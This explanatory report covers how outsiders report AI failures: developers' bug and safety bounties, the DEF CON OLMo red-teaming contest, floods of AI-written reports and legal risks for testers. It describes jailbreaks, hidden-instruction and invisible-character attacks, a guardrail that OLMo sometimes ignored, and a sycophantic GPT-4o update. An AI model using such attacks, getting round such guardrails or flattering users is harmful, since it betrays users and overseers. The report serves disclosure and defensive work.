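- **Proactive:** 46 companies (17%) made clear how to report at least some AI problems. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encouraged such reports. Another 29, including Apple and Amazon, simply added AI products or problems to their existing rules. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, kept AI problems out of the main programme but offered another route without a reward.
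- **Silent:** 115 companies (44%) had a channel but no guidance on AI problems.
- **Restrictive:** 103 companies (39%) either had no channel, which was true of 96 of them, or explicitly refused all reports about AI.

A company with no rules on AI problems may still accept a report about one. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no such rules but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code through its agent. The 18% is therefore roughly the share of companies whose policies would give a reporter some idea of what to expect, not the share that would act on a report about AI.

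Piao and colleagues compared company policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated up to December 2024 and involving 47 of the 264 companies. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation made up 15%. Only 5% of the companies, or about 13, expressly accepted reports of such problems. About a fifth of the company references in the incidents were to OpenAI, which appeared especially often in those involving misinformation. Its policy described misinformation as "strictly out of scope".

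Part of this mismatch arises because the database relies on news coverage, which features offensive chatbots more often than data leaks that engineers fix quietly, while disclosure policies come from a tradition of reporting security bugs. Piao and colleagues recommend separate channels for safety problems rather than extending bug bounties to cover misinformation. They also want companies to track trends in the reports and share data with researchers.

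Company policies also change quickly. The researchers counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, most since 2023, and the largest developers have changed their programmes again since August 2025.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept now

OpenAI has the most channels. Security researchers can report traditional security weaknesses through its Security Bug Bounty. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for other problems that could cause harm. It covers attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's own information, and ways around account bans.

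OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. If an AI garbled a patient's medication schedule, the flaw might meet the first condition, but it would be unreasonable to expect the patient to propose the remedy.

OpenAI runs a separate private programme that offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many questions, if it defeats the company's protections against biological misuse (OpenAI, 2026). Participants have to apply and sign a secrecy agreement. OpenAI encourages people to report jailbreaks and hallucinations in general through "dedicated channels", but a newcomer would learn little from that phrase about where to send a report.

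The most likely channel for an ordinary person is OpenAI's *Report Content* form, which covers policy violations and illegal content. It has space for links to the content and an explanation of which law it breaks. OpenAI warns that it may not be able to act without enough information. People can also report content inside ChatGPT, and they can report a publicly shared conversation without signing in to OpenAI. None of these options fits the patient well, because she has no link and an accidental wrong dose may not break a policy or a law.

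Anthropic has a public bug bounty on HackerOne for weaknesses in its infrastructure and code. The May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but people can email the company about "safety issues, jailbreaks, or similar concerns" if they include enough detail to replicate them. As written, this is the broadest invitation from the three companies, and it doesn't require people to be customers. But the patient still couldn't provide enough detail, because they never saw what the product company's software sent to the model.

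Like OpenAI, Anthropic treats biological threats separately. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about them. Participants must apply and sign a secrecy agreement, and they can't publish their findings without permission, even after a fix. People outside the programme can report the same kind of jailbreak through a public form on Anthropic's help site. For other harmful or illegal content, Anthropic's *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content* directed users in 2025 to the thumbs-down button below each answer.

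Google launched a dedicated bug bounty for AI in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it covers attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters, among other things. SecurityWeek lists jailbreaks, "alignment issues" and prompt injection as out of scope, but Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack. Google seems to judge an attack by its effect, treating a hidden instruction as a security problem if it leaks someone's email but as a content problem if it only produces rude text.

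Google still wants reports of content problems, but "via in-product feedback", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. This makes some sense, because an in-product report can include details of the model and the conversation that a person would struggle to supply. But only someone using the product can send one. The patient isn't using it, and if the note-taking company had built its software on a Google model, the doctor might not see Google's feedback button either.

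| Problem | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of another customer's data | Security Bug Bounty | Public bug bounty | AI bug bounty |
| Universal jailbreak for biological threats | Private bounty, by application | Private bounty, by application, or public form | In-product feedback |
| Other jailbreaks | "Dedicated channels" | Email | In-product feedback |
| Harmful answer seen by a user | In-product report or content form | Thumbs-down button or email | In-product feedback |
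| Wrong answer that harms a non-user | Content form, if it breaks a policy or law | Email, with enough detail to replicate it | No clear route |

*How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, from the French developer Mistral, invites reports of anything "that you consider harmful", as well as illegal content and breaches of Mistral's policy. The reporter gives Mistral the right to look at the reported content and use it to improve its services, which might worry someone whose report includes medical details.

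### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept the 2023 commitments, and the average for third-party reporting was 34%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 100%. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta scored 50%, and the other eight scored zero. The study singled out third-party reporting as one of two particularly weak areas.

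A company can score zero and still have a channel. Apple and Nvidia both scored zero, yet Piao and colleagues put them among the companies whose bug reporting rules included AI products or problems. Cohere also scored zero, although it offered an alternative route for AI reports. The scores depend on particular indicators, including whether the company has set up bounties, contests or prizes, so they are best read as a measure of visible effort to invite reports.

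OpenAI had a score of 100% in August 2025, even though it was still directing reports about its models' answers away from its bug bounty.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades developers on what they disclose, including whether they clearly define a process for "external parties" to disclose "model vulnerabilities or flaws". Separate indicators cover whether they disclose a way to submit user feedback and whether they disclose security and misuse incidents. Separating flaws from feedback is sensible, since a thumbs-down button could satisfy the feedback indicator without helping a researcher who has found a serious fault. But these indicators concern what a company publishes, so a developer could presumably meet them with a clear policy that excludes hallucinations, or with a mailbox that nobody checks.

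### Hospitals, public agencies, banks and employers

The hospital is the organisation closest to the patient, and there is very little evidence on deployers like it. Piao and colleagues excluded companies that only add an AI chatbot to their websites, which ruled out most banks, hospitals and employers. None of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared belongs to a bank, hospital or employer as a deployer.

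A few companies in the Piao sample serve the public directly and have AI as only part of their business. Nubank, a digital bank, had "temporarily" excluded reports about applications built on language models, and Tripadvisor refused reports of attacks on its AI systems. But Skyscanner, a travel search company, gave outsiders a sample query for testing its AI for bias, and Priceline, which sells travel, considered reports of harmful or misleading answers case by case. A consumer business can therefore accept reports about its AI's answers, but these are internet companies with experienced security teams, so they are a poor guide to what a hospital does.

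Some deployers must have a channel for security reports. Longpre and colleagues note that US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors have to adopt vulnerability disclosure policies, and that the EU's NIS 2 Directive places a similar duty on operators of critical infrastructure. So a researcher who finds that an agency's chatbot reveals other people's records should have somewhere to report it. These rules are much less useful to someone the same chatbot has misinformed about a benefit, because a wrong answer usually isn't a security weakness.

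Neither study examined whether patients, benefit claimants, borrowers or job applicants can report a failure of the AI that a deployer uses. They may be able to, since hospitals and banks already take complaints, and a complaint about a wrong dose or a refused loan could reach someone who realises that software was involved. Evidence is missing on whether complaints staff then ask about AI, record which product was used, or tell the supplier.

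Researchers could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply by applying Piao and colleagues' method to a sample of hospitals, agencies, banks and large employers. They would need to check complaint forms as well as security pages, and to send some test reports, since a general complaint form might work well for an AI failure even if it doesn't mention AI.

Job applicants may have the hardest time finding a channel. An applicant rejected by a screening tool may not know that the employer used one, let alone who made it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another developer's model either forward relevant reports to that developer or disclose which AI services they use and direct people to the right policy. The same advice would suit deployers, such as employers that use screening tools.

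### Is customer support or a security address enough?

A small company could fairly reply that it doesn't need a special channel, because anyone with a problem can contact customer support or the security team. Piao and colleagues themselves recommend that companies with no channel start by publishing an email contact, and Cursor's fix shows that a general security channel can handle an AI flaw.

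Companies also have good reason to worry about accepting reports too freely. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes a flood of inaccurate or fabricated reports, written with generative AI, that has forced some companies to suspend their bounties. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of the problem and reserves the right to close AI-written reports that contain false positives or purely theoretical findings. Paying for every wrong answer from a chatbot would make the flood much worse, since anyone can keep producing them.

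But this is an argument against paying for all reports, and a company can accept reports without paying. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel argue that a good channel lets people submit flaws anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes them, and helps the company sort the reports it receives. They write that many companies offer only an email address, which does none of this.

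Some evidence suggests that AI reports can be worthwhile when a company has built a channel for them. Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year that its bug bounty covered them. About one in six led to a mitigation, similar to the rate across all its bug bounties, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. But those reports came from people hunting for security bugs under Google's rules, so the rate for complaints from the public could be much lower.

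The best test of a general-purpose form comes from *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. In September 2025, CCDH researchers opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders, and sometimes told the chatbot that the material was for a presentation. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful responses separately through OpenAI's content form. Over the next two weeks they received one reply, which arrived after seven days and did not identify which report it answered.

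The test was small, and all 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI's staff or software may have treated them as duplicates. CCDH also measured whether OpenAI replied, not whether it fixed the problems, and OpenAI could have used the reports without replying. But according to the current form, people should receive a message confirming that their report has arrived. A child who reports that a chatbot helped to plan a suicide and hears nothing can't know whether anyone read the report.

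Security researchers generally get better treatment. Among the policies that mention AI in the Piao study, 65% included a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the other policies. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of potential vulnerabilities within three business days, but its rules don't clearly cover people who email about a model's answers. Extending the promise to them would take little work, at least for an automatic acknowledgement with a reference number, which the sender could quote when following up.

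## Can an outsider produce a report that a company can act on?

A company can act on a report if its staff can confirm the failure, find the cause and pass the problem to someone able to fix it. Few outsiders can supply everything the staff need to do this. A researcher who tests models for a living comes fairly close, but the patient with the garbled medication note has little more than the note and her knowledge of which tablets she takes.

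### What the recipient needs

The recipients and coordinators whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted reports to include the model, its version, the access route and the location. They also wanted to know whether the reporter had already published the problem or was about to, since that makes a fix more urgent. Of the 12 reporting systems compared, only Google's and the CERT Coordination Center's collect this information. To reproduce the failure, staff also need the settings, a transcript and the steps that led to it.

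The table compares what two outsiders can usually supply. The researcher uses the developer's own programming interface, and the patient has never used the software.

| Detail | Why the recipient needs it | Researcher | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | To send the report to the right team | Yes | No |
| Version | To check whether an update has already removed the fault | Usually | No |
| Access route | To tell a fault in the model from a fault in a product built on it | Yes | Only that the hospital used some software |
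| Settings and standing instructions | To recreate the same conditions | Their own, but not the developer's hidden filters | No |
| Location | To work out which laws apply | Yes | Yes |
| Transcript | To see exactly what went in and came out | Yes | Only the finished note |
| Steps to reproduce | To make the failure happen again | Yes | No |
| Whether it is already public | To decide how quickly to act | Their own plans, and whatever they can find online | The same |

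Although this table makes the patient look like a hopeless source, she knows that she takes the tablets every other day, which none of the companies know. If she also gives the date, the hospital and a copy of the note, the product company may be able to find the recording and the software's draft in its records. It can then fill in most of the missing details.

This works only if the records exist and the right company holds them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that deployers may not be able to monitor everything users put into a system, and that logging user data raises privacy concerns. For example, a hospital that deletes recordings after a week to protect patients' privacy also loses the best evidence of a wrong dose.

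The design of the form can help too. FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues built, first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. If the flaw involves abuse material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal.

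Security researchers who tried early versions complained that some questions had no "unknown" option. Without one, a person who doesn't know the model's version would have to guess or give up, and a wrong guess could lead engineers to investigate the wrong version.

### Why one bad answer proves little

An ordinary software bug usually reappears when someone repeats the same steps. But a language model typically chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a correct answer several times and then a wrong one.

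Suppose the note-taking product garbles 2% of notes about tablets that patients take every other day. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* come out right is 0.98^*n*, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − 0.98^*n*.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing the failure at least once | Chance of never seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 81.7% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 36.4% |
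| 150 | 95.2% | 4.8% |

A triager who tries five times and closes the report as "could not reproduce" will therefore miss this failure nine times out of ten. Even a fault that occurred in 45% of runs would escape five attempts about one time in twenty. Five attempts would be a reasonable check on the hidden-text attacks in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which must work at least half the time to qualify. But a 2% failure rate can matter a great deal in medicine. If the product drafts 10,000 such notes a year, 200 will be wrong.

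A report of "three failures in 150 runs" is much more useful than one alarming transcript, because triagers can use it to estimate how many attempts they will need to reproduce the failure. The estimate is rough, since three failures in 150 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%.

The calculation also assumes that every attempt uses the same model, instructions and input. If background noise in the consulting room caused the error in the patient's note, 150 attempts with a clean recording might never reproduce it.

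Developers can also change a model before anyone checks the report. OpenAI started withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within three days of finishing the release, so someone checking a complaint in ChatGPT a week later would have been testing a different version. The developer may have kept the old version, but outsiders usually can't use it.

It can also be unclear what rule the bad answer broke. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) discusses two cases in which lawyers gave courts legal citations that a language model had invented. Nobody had attacked the model, and such models were already known to invent things sometimes. The false citations could reflect the known failure rate or a deeper problem that the developer should have disclosed, depending on what the developer had said about the model's purpose and reliability.

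*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes that outsiders report flaws by showing that a model's behaviour falls outside the purposes and limits its developer has published. This lets people report failures that aren't security weaknesses, but it also gives companies an incentive to promise little, because failures are then harder to show.

### 495 hackers and one model

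The best test of whether outsiders can meet these demands took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund, according to McGregor and colleagues.

The organisers gave them a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. They had deliberately filled it with claims that OLMo could not meet, so there was plenty to disprove. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged each report on its significance, its evidence and whether the behaviour contradicted the documentation.

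The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show the panel only the failures. Spot checks exposed several people whose arguments didn't match their own data.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the reporter had shown a single example of a known kind of failure and the panel wanted evidence of a systematic flaw. This frustrated people from a security background, where one working attack is often enough. McGregor and colleagues describe a flaw report as a scientific argument and each review as a miniature peer review. That is a lot to expect of someone at a hacking contest, and even more to expect of a patient.

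After the early complaints, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and kept a $500 bounty for systematic failures. People could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day. One security engineer objected to the original standard, collected $50 bounties, and objected again when his jailbreaks no longer qualified. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and went home with $2,350, including $1,000 for the "greatest body of work". McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

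Other disputes were about what counts as harm. Some answers were dangerous or harmless depending on why the person asked, and some depictions of religious figures are taboo in one culture but celebrated in another.

A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card could be read as supporting this use, although another document, which the participants hadn't received, ruled it out. The panel accepted the point and changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues think this warning makes a repeat of the invented citations much less likely among responsible users, but the model itself didn't change.

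The reports also helped the panel find a mistake in its own set-up. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to block harmful requests. When it detected one, the system only prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. The participants couldn't see this, so many of their reports described the effects without identifying the cause. If triagers had required a correct diagnosis, they would have discarded useful evidence.

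The exercise shows that outsiders can quickly learn to write usable reports, at least if they are technically skilled and reviewers are in the room to help. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without that in-person help. They also suspect that the panel coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds, and they expect the general public to send more varied reports that need specialist knowledge to judge. They advise an organisation that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use. A company that sells medical note-taking software can't realistically prohibit medical use, so it would need someone with clinical training to help with triage.

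### Good reports that went nowhere

A well-prepared report can still fail if nobody at the company knows what to do with it. Before ChatGPT existed, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues found that they could mislead language systems with characters that are invisible on screen or look identical to others. A sentence could look normal to a person while the software processed something different. They also found a related attack on source code, called Trojan Source.

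Boucher's team warned four suppliers of large language systems and nineteen suppliers of software development tools before publication, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge. Piao and colleagues write that the team received little response about the language systems, and that most of the providers made no fix at the time. The team were experts with a published method, so missing details probably do not explain the limited response.

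Companies now take such attacks more seriously. The Microsoft code change that Chen and colleagues describe removes invisible characters before a model processes them, and OpenAI and Google now pay for reports of some attacks that use hidden instructions. It isn't clear how much of this improvement Boucher's report caused.

The institutions that coordinate reports were also new to AI. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where the CERT Coordination Center is based, launched an AI security incident response team in August 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* lists the first lessons that the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described at a conference in 2024. They had found that vulnerabilities occurred throughout AI systems, that their complexity made triage and diagnosis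 harder, and that the tools for finding weaknesses weren't ready.

Another of their lessons was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", whereas McGregor and colleagues argue that "vulnerability" is not always a useful concept for systems that behave probabilistically. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Carnegie Mellon team served defence and national security organisations and dealt with weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Security procedures work well for a stolen model or a leaked database, but they help much less when a patient's note is wrong and nobody attacked the system.

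CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* adds that many new vendors are unprepared for reports from outsiders and surprised by the process. The coordinators compare the vendors' reactions to the stages of grief, beginning with denial and anger. They also observe that people don't always agree on what "fixing" an AI vulnerability would mean. Engineers can correct a faulty line of code and check that the bug is gone, but retraining a model might reduce a failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, and someone then has to decide whether that counts as fixed.

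Coordinators and AI researchers have since begun to work together more closely. CERT staff helped develop FLARE-AI. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, McIlvenny says that the AI community is "starting to learn the cybersecurity processes". The large developers also now have dedicated AI bounties, which did not exist when Boucher's team wrote to its four suppliers.

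### Too many reports to read

Triagers also have to deal with large numbers of AI-written reports about bugs that don't exist. The clearest case is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026, though the project still welcomes valid reports. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

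LWN, a news site about free software, recounts that Stenberg had tried gentler measures first. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people answered honestly for only three or four reports. He banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, though not well enough to stop the flood of reports.

In October 2026, Google also stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google had warned in March about reports of hallucinated bugs. The pause is due to last until the end of the year, with an update expected in early 2027, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming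 AI reports*.

Google responded to changes in the number and quality of reports by closing this disclosure programme for about three months, even though it has more experience of running such programmes than almost anyone. According to guidance led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a robust programme will let a supplier adjust to such changes.

Neither curl's bounty nor Google's open-source programme was set up for complaints about a chatbot's answers, so they are indirect evidence about AI failure reports. A channel for AI failures that pays nothing should attract less junk than a bounty does. But curl's staff can check an alleged bug against the code, while a triager told that a model fails 2% of the time may need 150 attempts to establish that the report is fabricated.

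Companies should not reject every report written with AI, because some are useful. Stenberg counts over 100 useful AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, according to the Swedish press report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Nobody knows what share of all AI-assisted reports these make up. Stenberg wrote in *Open Source Security in spite of AI* on 1 February 2026, the day after the bounty ended, that AI gives "the worst and the best" at the same time. Keverenge also describes AI agents at Google that find bugs buried in code for years, but these are the company's own tools, so they are little evidence of what outsiders can do.

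### What the filters cost newcomers

Companies can protect their triagers in several ways, and most of them make life harder for people who have never reported anything before.

The most popular remedy is to require proof. A demonstration that the recipient can run is much harder to fake than a confident written report. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), from an industry group that works on open-source security, tells people who use AI to find bugs to send a working demonstration in private. Wherever possible, they should also send a proposed fix and tests that would reveal the bug if it came back. CSET's *Securing AI*, an older paper from a Georgetown University research centre, also called for demonstrations, because defenders seem less able to confirm a weakness in an AI system without exploiting it.

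For AI failures, though, proof can be expensive. To show that a model fails 2% of the time, a researcher has to pay to run the same prompt a hundred times or more, and perhaps write a program to check the answers. Nobody outside the developer can propose a fix to a model whose inner workings are secret. The patient can't meet any of these requirements, even though her report is true.

Reputation scores are another option. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled the OLMo reports, can filter submissions by how well each person's earlier reports have fared, and McGregor and colleagues recommend that companies do this. It would address the weakness in Stenberg's bans, because a spammer who opened a new account would have no record, but honest newcomers have no record either. The security engineer at DEF CON spent much of his first day sending in reports that the panel rejected, and a strict reputation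 filter might have shut him out before he produced the best work of the event.

Ending payments is fairer to ordinary users, who mostly don't expect a reward, but it drives away researchers who need the income. The OLMo panel compromised by paying small bounties, which kept people interested while they learned, but it soon had to limit the payments.

Companies can also use software to sort reports. It suits tasks such as grouping duplicates, and especially running a reported prompt 150 times, which would be tedious for a person but is fairly easy for a computer. Letting software decide which reports are genuine is riskier. Stenberg's list of AI's harms includes "AI security analyzers dismissing valid reports". A filter that scores technical language highly might also rank a fluent fake above a patient's clumsy but accurate account, and nobody would notice unless staff regularly read a sample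 of the rejected reports.

Some remedies require more work from the company instead of the outsider. McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing examples of successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, so that newcomers can see what reviewers want. They also reviewed reports in stages, spending more time only on those that passed a quick check, and effectively ran a help desk.

A company could also require more evidence from some reporters than from others. It can reasonably expect someone asking for $500 to run a prompt 150 times. Someone reporting a wrong dose should only have to give the date, the place, the note and the correct dose, and the company should search its own records for the rest. If the search finds nothing, staff can keep the complaint and compare it with later ones, since a failure too rare to reproduce may still show up as a pattern across many reports.

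## What legal and personal risks does an outside reporter run?

The risks depend mostly on how the person found the failure. The patient with the garbled medication note ran no tests and never accepted the software's terms of use, so nobody has an obvious reason to sue her. Her main risk is to her privacy, because a useful report contains her medical details. A researcher who sends a model 150 hostile prompts to measure how often it fails has probably broken the developer's terms of service, and their report describes in detail how they did it.

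### Account bans

An AI company's terms of service are a contract, and they normally require customers to follow a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. If someone breaks the policy, the company can close their account or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the work that uncovers flaws, such as jailbreaking. The companies wrote these rules to stop abuse, but a researcher who asks a model for instructions for making something dangerous, in order to test it, breaks them too.

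The best-documented ban is that of Reid Southen, an artist who published evidence that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him, then banned two more accounts he opened to finish the project, and kept his subscription fees. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned people whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen later co-authored the 2024 paper.

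Longpre and colleagues also know of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public interest research, but they withhold most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Readers therefore can't tell how common the suspensions were or whether the companies had good reasons for them.

Enforcement seems to vary a good deal between companies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a team that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study of jailbreaks, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The team did not report any trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

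A ban can disrupt far more than one project if a researcher's other work depends on the same account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that the implied threat of a ban discourages people from demonstrating safety flaws at all. According to the longer 2024 paper, some researchers wait for others to go first or study milder problems instead. The researchers who wrote it base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it may understate the problem because it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

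An outside reporter can avoid a ban by testing a model that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, on their own computer. This doesn't help someone who wants to test a closed product that millions of people use.

### Computer-misuse and anti-circumvention law

Researchers in the United States also worry about two laws that could turn a broken rule into a lawsuit or even a crime.

The first is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Testers face the argument that breaking a website's terms ends their authorisation to use it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this reading of the Act has prevented researchers from testing algorithms, since a breach of a site's terms could carry fines and prison. In 2021 the Supreme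 Court interpreted the Act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether a contract can determine what access a person has.

Since 2022, the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This policy covers someone who looks for a way to steal data from a chatbot, but it may not cover someone who tests whether the chatbot discriminates. The bounty platform HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The policy also doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

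AI companies don't seem to have sued many testers, if any. In the nearest example in the 2024 paper, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI responded by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But OpenAI had unusual reasons to allege this while defending itself in court, so the example doesn't show how it would treat a researcher who reported a flaw.

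The second law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption for testing AI systems, and in October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing it. The office's reasons mostly helped the researchers, because it concluded that their usual methods don't break this law.

To violate Section 1201, a person has to "circumvent" a measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The Office considered three kinds of measure:

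- **Account requirements:** A login page does control access. But someone who opens a new account after a ban logs in with a valid password, and most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention.
- **Rate limits:** These restrict how quickly a user can send requests. A researcher who adds delays between requests is mostly complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
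- **Guardrails:** These are the filters and training that make a model refuse some requests. They don't lock anything, since an almost endless variety of prompts will pass them. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another US agency, agreed about accounts and rate limits but only partly about jailbreaks. It thought someone could break the law by using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions, which developers train the model not to reveal.

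The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that researchers can now cite the Office's reasoning if a company threatens them under Section 1201, but they still have no exemption, and a court could disagree with the Office. The law probably still prohibits breaking encryption to study a model for bias, because the existing exemption covers only security research.

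The Office also doubted that Section 1201 was deterring researchers, because nobody had given it a specific example of a project abandoned because of the law. It attributed researchers' difficulties to the companies' control over their own platforms. This seems right about Section 1201, and it suggests that account bans are a more pressing problem for most testers than copyright law.

Researchers can ask for exemptions every three years. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for the current round closed in August 2026, and supporters of the proposed exemptions have until 7 December to submit their first comments.

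### Secrecy agreements and lost work

A company that wants to silence a tester who has signed a secrecy agreement can sue for breach of contract, without having to argue that the tester's work was hacking. This risk applies to many paid red-teamers and everyone in OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties. If one of them finds a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model, warning the rival could break the agreement.

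Even a public disclosure policy can restrict what people publish. CyberScoop reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's policy prohibited researchers from revealing a vulnerability to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

Testers may also lose future work without breaking any rule. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides whom to use for each job, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year. If the company stopped calling someone who had published an embarrassing finding, that person would struggle to prove why. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helps them get into its access programmes. Whether or not this is true, researchers who believe it have a reason to avoid annoying the company.

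### Staying anonymous

Anonymity protects a reporter against most of these risks, but few reporting forms allow it. The shared FLARE-AI form, which Longpre and colleagues describe as "stateless by default", lets people write and download a report without giving their name or leaving a copy on a server, then decide where to send it.

Leaving out a name may not keep a reporter anonymous, though, because the details that make a report useful often reveal who sent it. If a report includes a transcript and the developer keeps logs, its staff can search for the same words and find the account. Similarly, the date, the hospital and the dose would probably identify the patient to the hospital even if she didn't sign the complaint.

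Alternatively, the recipient can know who the reporter is but keep it confidential. This allows follow-up questions and makes it easier to pay a bounty, but the reporter has to trust the recipient, which may be the company they are complaining about. A coordinator could relay the report, but it would have to remove identifying details first.

### Illegal images of children

People usually attach evidence to a report, but they must not attach a sexual image of a child that an AI system has produced, even if the image is entirely synthetic.

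Having or passing on the image can be an offence, whatever the person's motive. Someone who saves a screenshot and emails it to the developer has both possessed and distributed it, and the employee who opens the email then has a copy too. Prompting a model to see whether it will produce such an image can also be a crime.

In the United States, people should report such images to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. In the United Kingdom, they can report them to the Internet Watch Foundation, and elsewhere to a national hotline or the police. They should describe where and when they saw the image and should not copy or forward it.

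Few AI reporting forms explain any of this. In the FLARE-AI survey, only the AI Incident Database's form included guidance on these images, although Google's bug bounty directs people to a separate form for illegal content. The omission is serious because someone who follows the usual advice to include all the evidence could commit a crime.

The same laws make it difficult to check whether a model can produce such images. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that no US federal law protects companies or researchers who test for this. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has federal authorisation to handle the material. Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, but this is no defence against federal charges. Engineers at Thorn, a child protection nonprofit, say they would do more testing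 if they knew which parts were legally risky.

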